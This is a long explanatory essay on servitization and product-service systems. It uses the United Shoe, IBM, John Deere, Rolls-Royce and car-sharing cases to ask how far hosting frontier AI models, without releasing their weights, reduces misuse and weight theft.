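# Selling access instead of the product: servitization and hosted-only frontier AI

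## What servitization is, and what it would have to do for AI safety

Servitization is a term from management research for a manufacturer's shift from selling machines to selling services around them. In the strongest version, the firm keeps the machine and sells only its use or the work it does. Most of the strongest AI models are sold this way. The developer keeps the model on computers that it or a cloud partner controls, and customers send requests over the internet and receive only the answers. Many writers on AI risk count this as a safety advantage. The size of that advantage depends on what the developer can do with the control it keeps, and on what a refused customer can get elsewhere.

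The word "servitization" dates from 1988, and at first it did not imply that the maker keeps the product. *Servitization of business* (Vandermerwe and Rada, 1988) described companies in almost every industry adding services to their goods, until the customer bought a "bundle" of goods, services, support, self-service and knowledge. *Servitization of business updated* (Vandermerwe and Erixon) gives an example from the period. Customers of SKF, the Swedish bearing maker, were choosing, fitting and lubricating their bearings badly, which stopped their factories. SKF began to sell help with all of this and set its price by what the customer saved. It could do so without keeping ownership of the bearings.

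The narrower meaning came later, when *The servitization of manufacturing*, by Baines, Lightfoot and colleagues, reviewed two decades of papers and proposed redefining servitization as a shift from selling products to selling "product-service systems", a term from a separate, Scandinavian line of research on sustainability. Over the following years the two terms became nearly synonymous, according to *Structuring Servitization-Related Research*. Even this meaning is broader than the AI case, because some product-service systems leave the product with the buyer.

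### Three classes of product-service system

A product-service system is a product and a service sold together to meet a need. In *Eight types of product–service system*, the industrial ecologist Arnold Tukker (2004) distinguished eight types, which fall into three classes according to who owns the product and what the customer pays for. In *Business Models*, Faludi, Bakker and Balkenende (2025) explain them using a washing machine as an example.

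In a product-oriented system, a household buys a washing machine and also pays for something extra, such as a repair contract. In a use-oriented system, the customer leases or shares a machine that someone else owns, but still operates it. Tukker's *Product-Service Systems* mentions Swedish apartment buildings, where the housing association normally provides a shared washing machine. In a result-oriented system, people drop off dirty clothes and collect clean ones. They never touch the machine, and the laundry can use any machine it chooses.

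The boundaries between the categories are loose. When copier makers charge by the print, the customer still operates the copier, yet the usual scheme classifies payment per unit of service as paying for results. Airlines' hourly payments for jet engines are hard to classify for the same reason.

### What an AI developer keeps

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, which largely determine what the model produces from a given input. To run a model (engineers call this inference), a computer loads the weights and calculates an answer to each request. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can do this. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Copying the weights costs very little by comparison.

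Hosting a model means running it on one's own servers for other people to use. Customers of a hosted-only model get an app or a programming interface that their own software can send requests to, while the weights stay on the host's servers. The governance researcher Toby Shevlane named controlled arrangements of this kind "structured access". With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone may download, run and modify them. Some developers offer intermediate options, such as letting customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further for a particular purpose) without receiving the weights.

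Distillation lets a developer copy some of a model's abilities without having its weights. The developer collects the outputs of a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate them.

AI offerings fit Tukker's classes reasonably well. A firm that releases open weights and charges for installation, training or support is product-oriented, because the customer has the model and buys help with it. A subscription to a hosted chatbot is use-oriented, since the customer operates a model that the provider keeps. Charging by the amount of text processed looks more like charging for a copier by the page. A result-oriented provider would sell, for example, a list of flaws in a client's software. It would run the model, check the findings and deliver the list, and the client would never write a request. AI agents can already help find such flaws. The *International AI Safety Report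 2026* cites Google's Big Sleep, which helps security researchers find previously unknown ones.

Selling results gives the customer the least to work with. A client who receives a list of flaws can still misuse the list but, unlike a subscriber, cannot use the model for another purpose.

### Ownership as the right to decide what the contract leaves out

A seller who hands over the product can forbid harmful uses in the contract, but no contract covers everything. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. In their theory, to own an asset is to hold the residual rights over it. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book. If new information makes a second print run worthwhile and the contract doesn't mention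 one, the owner of the printing press decides whether it happens.

Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a power plant that is built next to a coal mine and signs a contract for many years of coal. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter. Nobody had thought to specify it in the contract, so whoever owns the mine decides which coal to dig.

Terms of service for an AI model have the same kind of gap. A developer can prohibit fraud and hacking, but it cannot list every harmful use or every ability that users will discover after release. If the developer has kept the weights, it can refuse a new harmful use the day it is discovered, but if it has published them, it can only rely on its licence. Meta's licence conditions for its Llama models give it a legal claim over how people use them, but the copies run on other people's machines.

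A safety argument needs more than this theory provides, however. Grossman and Hart assume that common ownership does not by itself make anything new observable, though they allow in a footnote that a right to audit may sometimes belong to the owner. A firm can own a machine in a customer's building without knowing what the customer does with it. An AI developer can see how customers use its model because their requests pass through its servers, but it could keep title to the model even if they did not.

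Ownership also depends on enforcement. Grossman and Hart themselves exclude from the owner's rights anything that another party has "taken by force". *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* criticizes this school for assuming perfect enforcement, when in practice measuring and policing an asset cost money and other people capture parts of it. The objection is stronger for a file than for a printing press, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place.

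A seller's retained control also creates risks for the customer, which indirectly affects safety. Hart's power plant, if it expects the mine to exploit its position, may build midway between several mines and accept the extra transport costs. A business that depends on a hosted model faces a similar risk, because the developer may raise the price, alter the model or cut off access. Even honest customers therefore have a reason to keep an alternative ready, and their demand probably helps to pay for alternatives that dishonest users can also reach.

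### Misuse and theft

Misuse and weight theft are separate dangers, and selling access instead of the product affects them differently. Misuse is harmful use of a model by a person or organisation. A fraudster who opens an account and asks for phishing emails is misusing the service, but the developer still has control of the weights and can close the account. Weight theft is unauthorised copying of the weight files, after which the thief needs no account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves could remove the safeguards (the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to prevent harm) from the most capable models, and would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain a legitimate developer.

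Hosting lets the developer screen every request for misuse. It also leaves fewer places to steal the model from, because customers never receive a copy. But it keeps the remaining copies worth stealing. Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, whereas leading closed models attract thieves ranging from amateur hackers to states. A developer could filter misuse well but secure its servers poorly. Distillers use the service, perhaps in breach of its terms, to copy some of the model's abilities without obtaining its weights, so distillation is a separate problem from both misuse and theft.

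### The claim and four questions

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for hosting. It says that many existing safety protocols assume a developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release, and that open release takes these powers away from the developer. It infers that hosted models can tolerate higher risk thresholds, because safeguards and restricted access reduce some of the risk. Part of the team works at Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open models itself, so this is a concession. The argument is about what developers are able to do, and it does not measure how much harm they prevent.

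The claim to test is that a developer who keeps the weights and sells only access thereby lowers both harmful use by customers and the risk of weight theft. Four questions apply to any provider that keeps its product, whether the product is a leased machine or a chatbot:

1. Can the provider see the use?
2. Can the provider stop the use?
3. Can the provider change or withdraw the product?
4. Can the user get the same thing elsewhere?

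Some providers can see more than others of how customers use their products. Copier makers monitor their machines remotely, which Tukker says gives them excellent insight into how people use them, but they see the number of pages printed, not the text. The host of an AI model receives the text of the request, which is far more than most lessors learn. Even so, Tse and colleagues call the provider's view of actual downstream use narrow. A request to find weaknesses in a program may read the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker.

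Stopping misuse takes more than detecting it. A provider that reads its logs a week later can close an account, but the harm may already have happened. A filter can refuse a request before the model answers, but only if it recognises the request as harmful. Developers have improved their safeguards, but attackers who try to get around them still succeed at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

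Hosted and open-weight models differ most in the developer's ability to change the product after release. A host can fix a fault for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it or recall the old one. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down a download page, which puts off casual users, but copies survive elsewhere.

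The fourth question is about the market rather than the provider. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that leading closed models were less than a year ahead of leading open-weight models on prominent benchmarks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published that August, puts the usual lag at only several months. Benchmarks are a rough guide to what a criminal can accomplish, but if these estimates are about right, much of what a hosted model could do a year ago is now available from models that no provider can switch off.

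### A simple illustration

The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how substitutes eat into the benefit of blocking. Suppose that a provider blocks a share *b* of harmful use, and that a share *s* of those blocked find a substitute and do the same harm with it. Then

share of harm avoided = *b* − *bs* = *b*(1 − *s*).

Suppose the provider blocks 80% of harmful attempts (*b* = 0.8) and half of the blocked attempts succeed elsewhere (*s* = 0.5). Out of 100 attempts, 20 get past the provider, 40 are blocked but succeed elsewhere, and 40 fail. The provider can truthfully report that it blocked 80% of harmful use, but total harm fell by only 40%.

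Perfect blocking would raise the share of harm avoided only to 50%, because the share can never exceed 1 − *s*. Halving *s* to 0.25, with blocking left at 80%, would raise it to 60%. The formula treats all attempts as equally harmful and every substitute as equal to the hosted model, so it understates the harm avoided when the substitute is weaker. If the substitute allows only half the harm, the share avoided in the original example is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or 60%. The formula does not cover theft, because the provider cannot block anything a thief does with a stolen copy.

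The *s* is based on what AI policy writers call marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. This idea is easy to abuse, because a developer may reason that one more release changes little when substitutes exist, and that release then gives the next developer another substitute to point to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

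### What servitization research leaves out

Over four decades, researchers of servitization have mostly studied questions that don't give values for *b* and *s*. Baines and colleagues found that the literature attributes the move to services to financial, strategic and marketing motives. Raddats, Kowalkowski and colleagues, in *Servitization*, sorted 219 papers from 2005 to 2017 into five themes: what services manufacturers offer, their strategy and structure, their motives and performance, their resources, and how they develop, sell and deliver the services. Harmful use by customers is not a theme, though a few papers may touch on it. Related work on product-service systems also covers environmental effects. Tukker assessed the economic and environmental potential of eight types of product-service system and concluded that most would bring marginal environmental improvements at best.

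The closest this literature comes to misuse is the careless customer. Tukker notes that a car-sharing firm has to budget for drivers who treat the car with less respect because they do not own it, and taking them to court is expensive. But these drivers damage the provider's own property, so the provider has a strong commercial reason to stop them. If a customer uses the car in a robbery and returns it clean and on time, the firm loses no money and may never find out. Evidence on this kind of harm to other people has to come from particular cases in which a provider kept the product and somebody recorded what customers did with it.

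## Shoe machines, early computers and tractors: control over machines on the customer's premises

The United Shoe Machinery Corporation began in 1899 as a merger of American shoe-machinery makers. By the mid-twentieth century it met more than 75% of US demand for shoe machines, and it leased the most important ones but never sold them. The US government sued the company in 1947 for monopolizing the trade. The trial lasted 121 days and left an unusually full record of how a firm controls machines it owns in other people's factories.

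### What United Shoe's leases allowed

United offered 342 types of machine: 178 only for lease, 42 only for sale, and 122 for either. The lease-only group included the complicated machines that earned the most money. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts reproduced the standard lease in full in *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp* (1953).

Under that lease, the machine remained United's property. The customer could use it only in one named factory, with its own employees, and only for the footwear work it was designed to do. The customer could not sublet the machine, or alter it without written consent, and had to buy all spare parts from United.

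United's staff could come in at any time to inspect the machines, watch them run or improve them. They could also attach counters that recorded the machines' movements. Customers had to leave the counters alone and report immediately, with an explanation, if one stopped working or its glass cover broke. Every month, customers sent United a record of each machine's work, or a form marked "Not in use" if it was idle. If a customer broke any condition, United could end the lease, enter the factory and take the machines away.

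United could therefore, in principle, monitor the use of its machines, stop it and change the machines. But it relied partly on customers to report their own use, and the rules about broken counters suggest that it expected some of them to cheat. Checking took many people. In 1951 United employed 828 travelling repairmen, whose visits also kept it informed about its customers' business.

United used much of this information against its competitors. The lease's "full capacity" clause obliged the customer to use the machine for all the work it could do. United enforced the clause against customers who used a competitor's machine, but not against those who did the work by hand or stopped doing it. The government presented 90 instances from 1927 to 1948 in which United had invoked this clause or similar ones. Florsheim, a shoe manufacturer, tried between 1931 and 1935 to return five machines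 and replace them with competitors' models, but United held it to the lease. In 1937 Lucille Footwear moved a competing machine to other work after United invoked the clause. United's president testified that the clause deterred factories from taking on competitors' machines.

So a lessor can influence what happens on a customer's premises, at least when it has a strong reason to. United lost revenue whenever a factory switched to a competitor, and a large machine on a factory floor is easy to notice. A car-sharing company would not lose revenue in this way if a customer used its car in a robbery, and it would find the robbery harder to notice.

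### The order to sell

Judge Charles Wyzanski ruled in 1953 that United had illegally monopolized the market. He did not consider its practices predatory or immoral. The repair service was excellent, hardly any customers complained, and leasing had allowed people with little capital to start making shoes. But he found that the leases kept competitors out. They ran for ten years, and a customer who returned a machine early to replace it with a competitor's had to pay part of the remaining rent, which United did not charge for most other early returns.

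Customers also depended on concessions that were not in the lease. For example, United waived its minimum monthly charges for four months of the year and repaired machines without charging for labour. It could have withdrawn either concession, and this discretion is an example of Grossman and Hart's residual rights. The court saw no sign that United planned to withdraw the concessions, but thought that the discretion gave it more psychological and economic control than a seller would have.

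The judge refused to split United into three companies. Instead he ordered it to offer for sale every type of machine it leased, and not to make leasing substantially more attractive than buying. New leases could last at most five years, and customers could return a machine after one year. United had to drop the full capacity clause and charge separately for repairs after the first month. It also had to license its patents for a reasonable royalty.

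The main purpose of the order to sell was to create a second-hand market that would compete with United's new machines. Competitors could also buy a machine, take it apart and copy whatever the patents did not cover. The judge noted that the law did not protect unpatented features, in answer to the possible objection that this gave competitors a free ride. In *United Shoe Machinery Corp. v. United States* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ruling.

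Another part of the order is more of a problem for anyone who wants a provider to screen its customers. United could no longer refuse to lease or sell a machine "except for good cause", and a customer it turned away could go to court, where United would have to prove its reasons. A risk of serious harm might well count as good cause, but a provider under such an order would need evidence against each customer it refused, and suspicion might not be enough.

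Economists and lawyers still disagree about whether the ruling was right. Blair and Boylston Herndon (2004), in *United Shoe Machinery Revisited*, conclude that United's practices mostly helped competition. Crandall and Elzinga (2016) studied ten monopoly cases, including this one, in which courts had ordered a company to change its conduct. They found that some of the orders produced only litigation and compliance costs, and that others probably left consumers worse off. The government, dissatisfied with the results, went back to court in the 1960s, and in 1969 United agreed to sell enough assets to bring its market share down to a third.

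### IBM's cards

IBM's early business was leasing tabulating machines, which sorted and added up data recorded as holes in paper cards. The lease ended if the customer used anyone else's cards. The US government sued over this condition under the Clayton Act, which prohibits leases that bar the customer from using a competitor's supplies if the effect may be to reduce competition substantially or create a monopoly.

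IBM argued in its defence that bad cards would make its machines fail. The machines read cards by electrical contact through the holes, so a card of the wrong thickness, or with a speck of carbon in it, could produce a wrong total. Such errors could be serious and hard to trace, and customers would blame the machine. IBM tested its own cards electrically for these defects.

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted in 1936 that the cards had to meet strict specifications, but rejected the conclusion that they therefore had to come from IBM. The parties had agreed that other manufacturers could make suitable cards, and that the paper mills supplying IBM could supply those manufacturers too. IBM also allowed the federal government to make its own cards if it paid 15% more rent, and the government had made large quantities that worked well in IBM's machines.

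IBM's card profits suggested another motive. The company sold three billion cards a year, 81% of the total, at a "substantial" profit. Over ten years, its machines brought in an average of $9.7 million a year and its cards $3.2 million. On those averages, 15% extra rent comes to about $1.46 million, or 46% of what the cards brought in. The government could therefore save money only if it made cards for roughly 55% of IBM's price or less, the figure the Court gives.

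The Court also said that IBM could instead have advertised its own cards, warned customers about poor ones, or made its leases conditional on cards that met the specification. No evidence showed that these measures would fail to protect IBM's reputation. The U.S. District Court (1935) had ordered IBM to cancel the offending conditions within six months and to notify every user, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision.

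Customers could now buy cards elsewhere but still could not buy the machines. A second case ended in a consent decree, a settlement that a court issues as a binding order. The decree in *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation*, which a federal court in New York issued in 1956, required IBM to offer its tabulating machines and computers for sale as well as for lease, and to sell parts to their owners.

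IBM also had to move its service bureaus into a separate company. A service bureau processed clients' figures on its machines and sent back the results for a fee. The separation was meant to stop IBM from favouring its own bureaus over independent ones that relied on IBM machines. Because clients never touched the equipment, a service bureau is a closer precedent for a hosted AI model than a leased tabulator is.

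### Why a maker would refuse to sell

Economists have proposed several reasons why a company might lease a machine but refuse to sell it. The reason matters here because a provider that keeps control of its product to raise prices may not use that control to prevent harm.

*Durability and Monopoly* (Coase, 1972) argued that a monopolist who sells a durable good ends up competing with itself. As an invented example, suppose a machine lasts ten years and costs nothing to make. Fifty factories would pay $1,000 for one, and another fifty would pay $400. The best single price is $1,000, which brings in $50,000, compared with $40,000 at $400. But once the first fifty have bought, the maker can earn another $20,000 by dropping the price to $400. The first fifty expect this, so they wait, and the maker has to charge about $400 from the start.

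Leasing solves the maker's problem. Suppose that fifty of the same factories would pay $100 a year in rent and the other fifty would pay $40. Renters remain in the market, so every year the maker compares $5,000 from fifty customers with $4,000 from a hundred, and it keeps the rent at $100. Bulow (1982), in *Durable-Goods Monopolists*, formalized this argument in a two-period model. A seller who cannot commit to limiting its later output overproduces in the second period, because the loss in value falls on earlier buyers. A lessor bears that loss itself because it still owns the old machines.

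Coase's theory requires short leases. A maker whose best customers are locked in for years can cut the price for everyone else without losing the rent those customers pay. United's leases originally lasted 17 years, and *United States versus United Shoe Machinery Corporation* (Masten and Snyder, 1993) and *The Leasing Monopolist* (Wiley, Rasmusen and Ramseyer, 1990) both treat this as strong evidence against Coase's explanation. When United later offered seven-year leases, its customers preferred ten-year ones. *The Leasing Monopolist* adds that Coase's problem mostly disappears when new buyers keep arriving, as they did in shoemaking. It also points out that if Coase's theory had applied to United, the 1953 order to shorten the leases would have made it easier for the company to charge monopoly prices.

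A related explanation also applies to long leases. Waldman (2004), in *Antitrust Perspectives for Durable-Goods Markets*, argues that a maker may want its used machines back so that it can scrap them. Customers who would have settled for an old machine then have to pay for a new one or go without, and the maker can charge more for new ones. The relevant evidence is what happened to the returned machines. United's leases prevented a second-hand market in its lease-only machines. It also bought some used machines for scrap, but the economist Carl Kaysen, who worked for Judge Wyzanski on the case, considered the number trivial.

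A maker may also lease so that it can charge by use. Wiley and colleagues imagine a profitable boot manufacturer and a struggling sandal maker. A monopolist would like to charge the boot manufacturer more for a machine, but the sandal maker could then buy one at the lower price and resell it. Leasing lets the monopolist prevent resale and charge for each pair of shoes. For one heel-attaching machine, United charged $1.25 a month plus a cent per pair. IBM could likewise charge by use through its cards, since customers who processed more data needed more of them.

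A charge per pair does not prove this motive, because it also protects the customer in a bad year, and heavy use wears a machine out. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether the charges followed wear or what each customer could afford. The court's figures compare United's pricing across types of machine rather than across customers. At 1950 rates, United expected to recover its ten-year investment in a welt-sewing machine with almost no competitors in 2.2 years. For a sole-attaching machine with a strong competitor, it expected to take six years.

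The most favourable explanation for leasing is that it assured quality. Masten and Snyder argue that leasing replaced a warranty and encouraged United to provide advice and service. A customer who pays monthly can refuse to renew if the machine turns out to be bad, whereas one who has paid in full has little leverage over the maker. United also charged for each pair of shoes made, so it lost that income while a machine was broken and had a reason to repair it quickly.

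If quality were the main reason, firms without market power would lease complicated machines too. Shoe-machinery makers had leased since the Civil War, before United existed, and most of United's American competitors also leased. Waldman doubts the quality explanation, because few firms refuse to sell at all and the known examples (United, IBM and Xerox) all had considerable market power. Both points can be true, since leasing may be good for customers even when refusing to sell is not.

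Most of IBM's customers went on renting after 1956, when they could finally choose to buy. This does not settle whether they liked renting, because Wiley and colleagues show that Coase's theory predicts the same behaviour. Someone who buys at a monopoly price loses money if the price later falls, and renting avoids that loss.

The length of the leases counts heavily against Coase's explanation for United, but the other explanations could all be partly right. None of them involves protecting third parties from harm. AI developers can have similar commercial reasons for hosting their models, so a developer's decision to keep its weights is weak evidence that it does so for safety.

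### John Deere: selling the tractor and keeping the software

John Deere, the American maker of farm machinery, sells its tractors and harvesters outright but keeps some control through the software that runs them. In 2015 it told the US Copyright Office that a buyer does not own this software but receives an implied licence to use it for the life of the vehicle. Some repairs require a diagnostic program, and for years Deere gave the full version only to its authorized dealers, so farmers could not always finish repairing tractors they owned.

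Unlike United's leases, software can stop a machine from a distance, and it works even against thieves, who would ignore a contract. In the spring of 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a Deere dealer. A Ukrainian businessman told CNN that some of the equipment was driven to Chechnya, where the thieves found that the machines had been locked remotely and would not start.

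But the lock did not bring the machines back. The same businessman said that the thieves could still sell the harvesters for parts, and that they appeared to have found advisers in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock. That August, at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, a security researcher known as Sick Codes demonstrated that he had taken full control of a Deere touchscreen console, and ran the video game *Doom* on it. He had spent months working on consoles in his own possession, which a remote attacker cannot do.

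A software lock therefore protects better than a lease against a thief in a hurry, but a skilled person who has the machine and plenty of time is more likely to defeat it. Proposals to send AI weights to customers inside locked hardware face the same problem, and ordinary weight files have no lock.

Deere's locks also affect honest owners, which led to another antitrust case. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, Illinois and Minnesota sued Deere for monopolizing repairs. They allege that Deere withheld its full repair software from farmers and independent mechanics, which pushed them towards its dealers and raised their costs. Deere denies breaking the law. In June 2025 a federal judge refused to rule for Deere on the written pleadings alone, so the suit continued.

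Deere has defended its restrictions partly by arguing that someone with full access to the software could disable a safety feature or the emission controls. That risk is real, as was the risk of a bad card in an IBM machine. The Supreme Court asked IBM whether a narrower rule would have given the same protection, and the question is worth asking of Deere too. A repair tool can read fault codes and register new parts without letting its user change the emission settings.

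An AI developer has a better answer to that question than IBM did, at least about the weights. IBM could write a specification for cards and inspect the ones its customers used, but a developer cannot check on weights in the same way once it has handed them over, so a licence is a poor substitute for keeping them. This argument would not justify requiring customers to buy the developer's other products, and it does not address the worry that keeping the strongest models in a few companies' hands concentrates power.

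## Jet engines by the hour and shared cars: what providers learn and how customers behave

A manufacturer that sells spare parts and repairs earns money when its machines break down. The British engine maker Rolls-Royce also offers a contract with the opposite incentive. The aircraft's operator pays a fixed price for every hour the engine flies, and Rolls-Royce pays for the repairs. Car-sharing companies charge for use too, but their customers have much less reason than an airline to look after the product.

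Rolls-Royce (2012) traces the hourly contract to 1962, when operators of a small business jet could buy a complete replacement service for the plane's Viper engines at a fixed cost per flying hour. Bristol Siddeley, which Rolls-Royce bought in 1966, made the Viper at the time. Rolls-Royce now owns the trademark "Power-by-the-Hour" and calls its current version for airlines TotalCare.

### Who pays for a breakdown

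Under the older time-and-materials arrangement, the customer pays for labour and parts each time an engine goes to the workshop. TotalCare customers instead pay a fee for each hour flown. According to Rolls-Royce's *TotalCare® is our premium risk transfer service*, the fee covers planned and unplanned workshop visits, and Rolls-Royce takes on the risk that an engine needs to come off the wing sooner than expected.

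An example with invented numbers shows how this changes the maker's incentives. Suppose an engine flies 3,000 hours between workshop visits, and each visit costs Rolls-Royce $3 million. On a time-and-materials contract, Rolls-Royce charges the airline $3.6 million per visit, so it makes $600,000, or $200 per hour flown. On an hourly contract, it charges $1,200 per hour flown and spends $1,000 of that on the workshop, so it again makes $200 per hour.

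Now suppose that better maintenance stretches the gap between visits to 3,750 hours. The profit on the time-and-materials contract falls to $160 per hour, because the airline comes in less often. The profit on the hourly contract doubles to $400, because the workshop now costs only $800 per hour. In general, if *T* is the number of hours between visits, *c* the cost of a visit, *m* the maker's profit on a visit and *p* the hourly price, then

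time and materials: profit per hour = *m*/*T*

hourly contract: profit per hour = *p* − *c*/*T*.

As *T* grows, the first falls and the second rises. Better maintenance also costs money, which the example leaves out, so the maker will improve the engine only as long as the savings cover that cost.

Rolls-Royce turned to selling maintenance to replace the spare-parts income it was losing as its engines became more durable. Smith (2013), in *‘Power-by-the-hour’*, reports an estimate that the profit margin on spare parts was seven times the margin on new engines. In the early 1980s a jet engine used up spare parts worth its original price in about eight years, while the Trent engines of the late 1990s took 25 years. Services grew from 25% of Rolls-Royce's revenue in 1991 to 53% in 2011, though part of the growth came from finance and leasing.

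### What the sensors report

A maker that pays for repairs wants to know about faults early. Smith argues that digital electronics made hourly contracts practical on a large scale. The powerful engines of the 1990s needed computers to control them. These computers collect sensor readings such as turbine temperature, fan speed and altitude, and record any departure from the engine's ideal operating range.

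In 2004 Rolls-Royce opened a centre in Derby, England, to monitor about 3,500 of its customers' engines around the clock. If an engine began to falter in the air, staff could look up its history and have mechanics ready when the aircraft landed. Rolls-Royce now advertises that it analyses data from every engine and every flight.

This is much better information than United Shoe got from its counters and monthly forms. The customer also has little reason to interfere with it, since an early warning saves Rolls-Royce a repair bill and keeps the airline's plane from being grounded. But Rolls-Royce learns only the condition of the engine from the readings, not who is on board or why the plane is flying.

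Rolls-Royce also has less power over the engine than "power by the hour" suggests. Many of its customers own their engines and buy only the maintenance by the hour, and TotalCare leaves the airline in "full operational control". Rolls-Royce can recommend that an engine come in for maintenance, but the airline decides where and when to fly. Rolls-Royce therefore sees a great deal about how an engine is used but cannot stop the airline from using it. Deere could stop a stolen harvester from working, although it could not bring it back.

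### Whether hourly contracts make engines more reliable

In 2003 Rolls-Royce took over engine maintenance for the US Navy's fleet of about 200 Goshawk training jets, at a fixed price per flying hour. Before the contract, about 70% of the engines had been ready for use at any time. Rolls-Royce guaranteed 80%, and two years later the Navy's programme manager reported 85%. The average time between engine removals had risen from 700 hours to more than 900. Smith also cites savings of $38 million for the Navy over the first three years. However, there was no comparison group, and a new contractor might have done better than the old arrangement under any form of payment.

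*Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen and Netessine, 2012) compares the two kinds of contract over the same period, using maintenance records supplied by Rolls-Royce. The records run from July 2002 to July 2007, when the company served some customers by the hour and others on time and materials. A 2009 working version of the paper describes 763 engines of five models, belonging to 62 customers. About 79% of the engines were on hourly contracts. The researchers measured reliability by the average flying hours between engine removals, whether for a fault or for planned maintenance.

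Engines on time-and-materials contracts did better in a simple comparison, flying an average of 3,712 hours between removals, against 3,369 for engines on hourly contracts. Adjusting for the model and age of the engine reduced the difference to 255 hours.

But the customers had chosen their own contracts. Netessine told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that airlines planning to use an aircraft heavily are more likely to choose an hourly contract, and heavily used engines need more repairs. Insurers have the same problem when the people who expect to claim buy the most cover.

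To correct for this, the researchers estimated two equations together. One used fleet size and engine model to predict which contract a customer chose. The other used the contract and the engine's model and age to predict the flying hours between removals. The method allows for a correlation between the unexplained parts of the two equations, which was about −0.46. Customers who were more likely than predicted to choose an hourly contract tended to have engines that came off the wing more often than predicted. After this correction, an hourly contract added 790 flying hours between removals, about 23% of the sample average.

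The estimated improvement in reliability was 10–25% in the working version and 25–40% in the published article. According to the article, the result is consistent with more frequent scheduled maintenance and with more careful work at each visit.

Without this correction, the result has the opposite sign. The correction assumes that the size of a customer's fleet affects its choice of contract but has no separate connection with reliability. In the working version, the median customer on an hourly contract had nine engines and the median customer on time and materials had two. If larger operators also look after their engines better, the estimated effect of the contract includes some of the effect of that better care. The estimate was also imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval of 32 to 1,548 hours once the researchers allowed for similarities between engines with the same owner. The data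 also left out engines that never came off the wing in the five years. The study is reasonable evidence that hourly contracts improve reliability, but the effect could easily be smaller than the published range.

### The service paradox

Taking responsibility for the product's performance can be good for customers but bad business for the manufacturer. *Servitization and Deservitization*, a review of the field by Kowalkowski, Gebauer and colleagues, traces the term "service paradox" to 2005 work by Gebauer and colleagues. The term describes manufacturers that invest heavily in services and do not earn the returns they expected.

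Neely (2008), in *Exploring the financial consequences of the servitization of manufacturing*, looked for the paradox in financial data on 10,028 firms in 25 countries. Manufacturers that also sold services had higher revenues than those that sold only goods, but lower profits as a share of sales. Smaller firms seemed to benefit from selling services, while larger ones seemed to have more trouble with it. Neely's slides on this research give the following shares. Each row adds up to slightly less than 100% because a few firms sold only services.

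| Share of | Manufacturers selling only goods | Manufacturers also selling services |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the sample | 68.7% | 29.5% |
| Revenues | 44.6% | 54.8% |
| Profits | 50.0% | 49.3% |
| Bankrupt firms | 45.8% | 52.3% |

By these figures, the firms that offered services earned about a fifth less profit per dollar of sales. They made up less than a third of the sample but more than half of the bankrupt firms, so they were about 2.7 times as likely as the other firms to be among the bankrupt ones.

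Services may not have caused the bankruptcies. Neely compared firms at one point in time, and a manufacturer whose products are selling badly may turn to services as a last resort. In *Should everybody be in services?*, Crozet and Milet (2017) followed French manufacturers that started to sell services between 1997 and 2007. *Measuring servitization* summarizes the results as small gains in profitability and sales. Following firms through the change is a better way to find its effect, so the French results are a good reason to doubt that services usually harm manufacturers.

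Neither result is much evidence about makers that keep ownership of the product. Neely sorted firms by their published business descriptions and counted many kinds of service. In the 2007 data, about 22% of firms offered design and development, 12% offered maintenance and support, and only about 1% offered leasing. The average therefore mostly reflects firms that sold their products and added services.

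Individual cases are more informative about the risks of charging by use. Dürr, a German company that makes painting equipment for car factories, offered to charge carmakers for each car painted instead of selling them the equipment. Its income then depended on how many cars they produced, which it found hard to predict, and it struggled to set the right fee. The business missed its financial targets and Dürr sold the service division. An hourly engine contract carries the same risk. This is one reason for a clause, mentioned by Guajardo and colleagues, that requires the customer to pay for a minimum number of flying hours each quarter.

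Other companies have retreated from services because their product and service businesses did not fit together. ThyssenKrupp, a German industrial group, built up a service division to make itself less dependent on swings in the steel market. It sold the division after the expected benefits to the rest of the group did not appear. Xerox told investors in 2013 that its move towards services was succeeding. Less than three years later it decided to split in two, partly because shareholders thought its market value was too low. The printing business kept the Xerox name, and most of the services went to a new firm called Conduent.

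Kowalkowski and colleagues call such retreats "deservitization" and note that researchers have studied them very little. These retreats suggest that relying on a business model for safety is risky. A company that keeps control of its product for profit may give it up when profits disappoint, and the people that control protected have no say.

### Sharing a car with strangers

An airline that pays for its engines by the hour still loses money when one fails. Guajardo and colleagues cite estimates that unexpectedly grounding a large, fully loaded aircraft can cost up to hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. Someone who borrows a shared car loses almost nothing by wearing out the clutch, because the damage will probably appear during somebody else's trip. This difference in cost explains why the drivers Tukker describes are careless.

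Bardhi and Eckhardt (2012), in *Access-Based Consumption*, interviewed customers of Zipcar, an American car-sharing company. The customers did not think of the cars as theirs and felt little connection with other users. They looked after their own interests and expected others to do the same. Zipcar tried to build a community around its brand, but customers mostly relied on the company to watch everyone and punish those who broke the rules.

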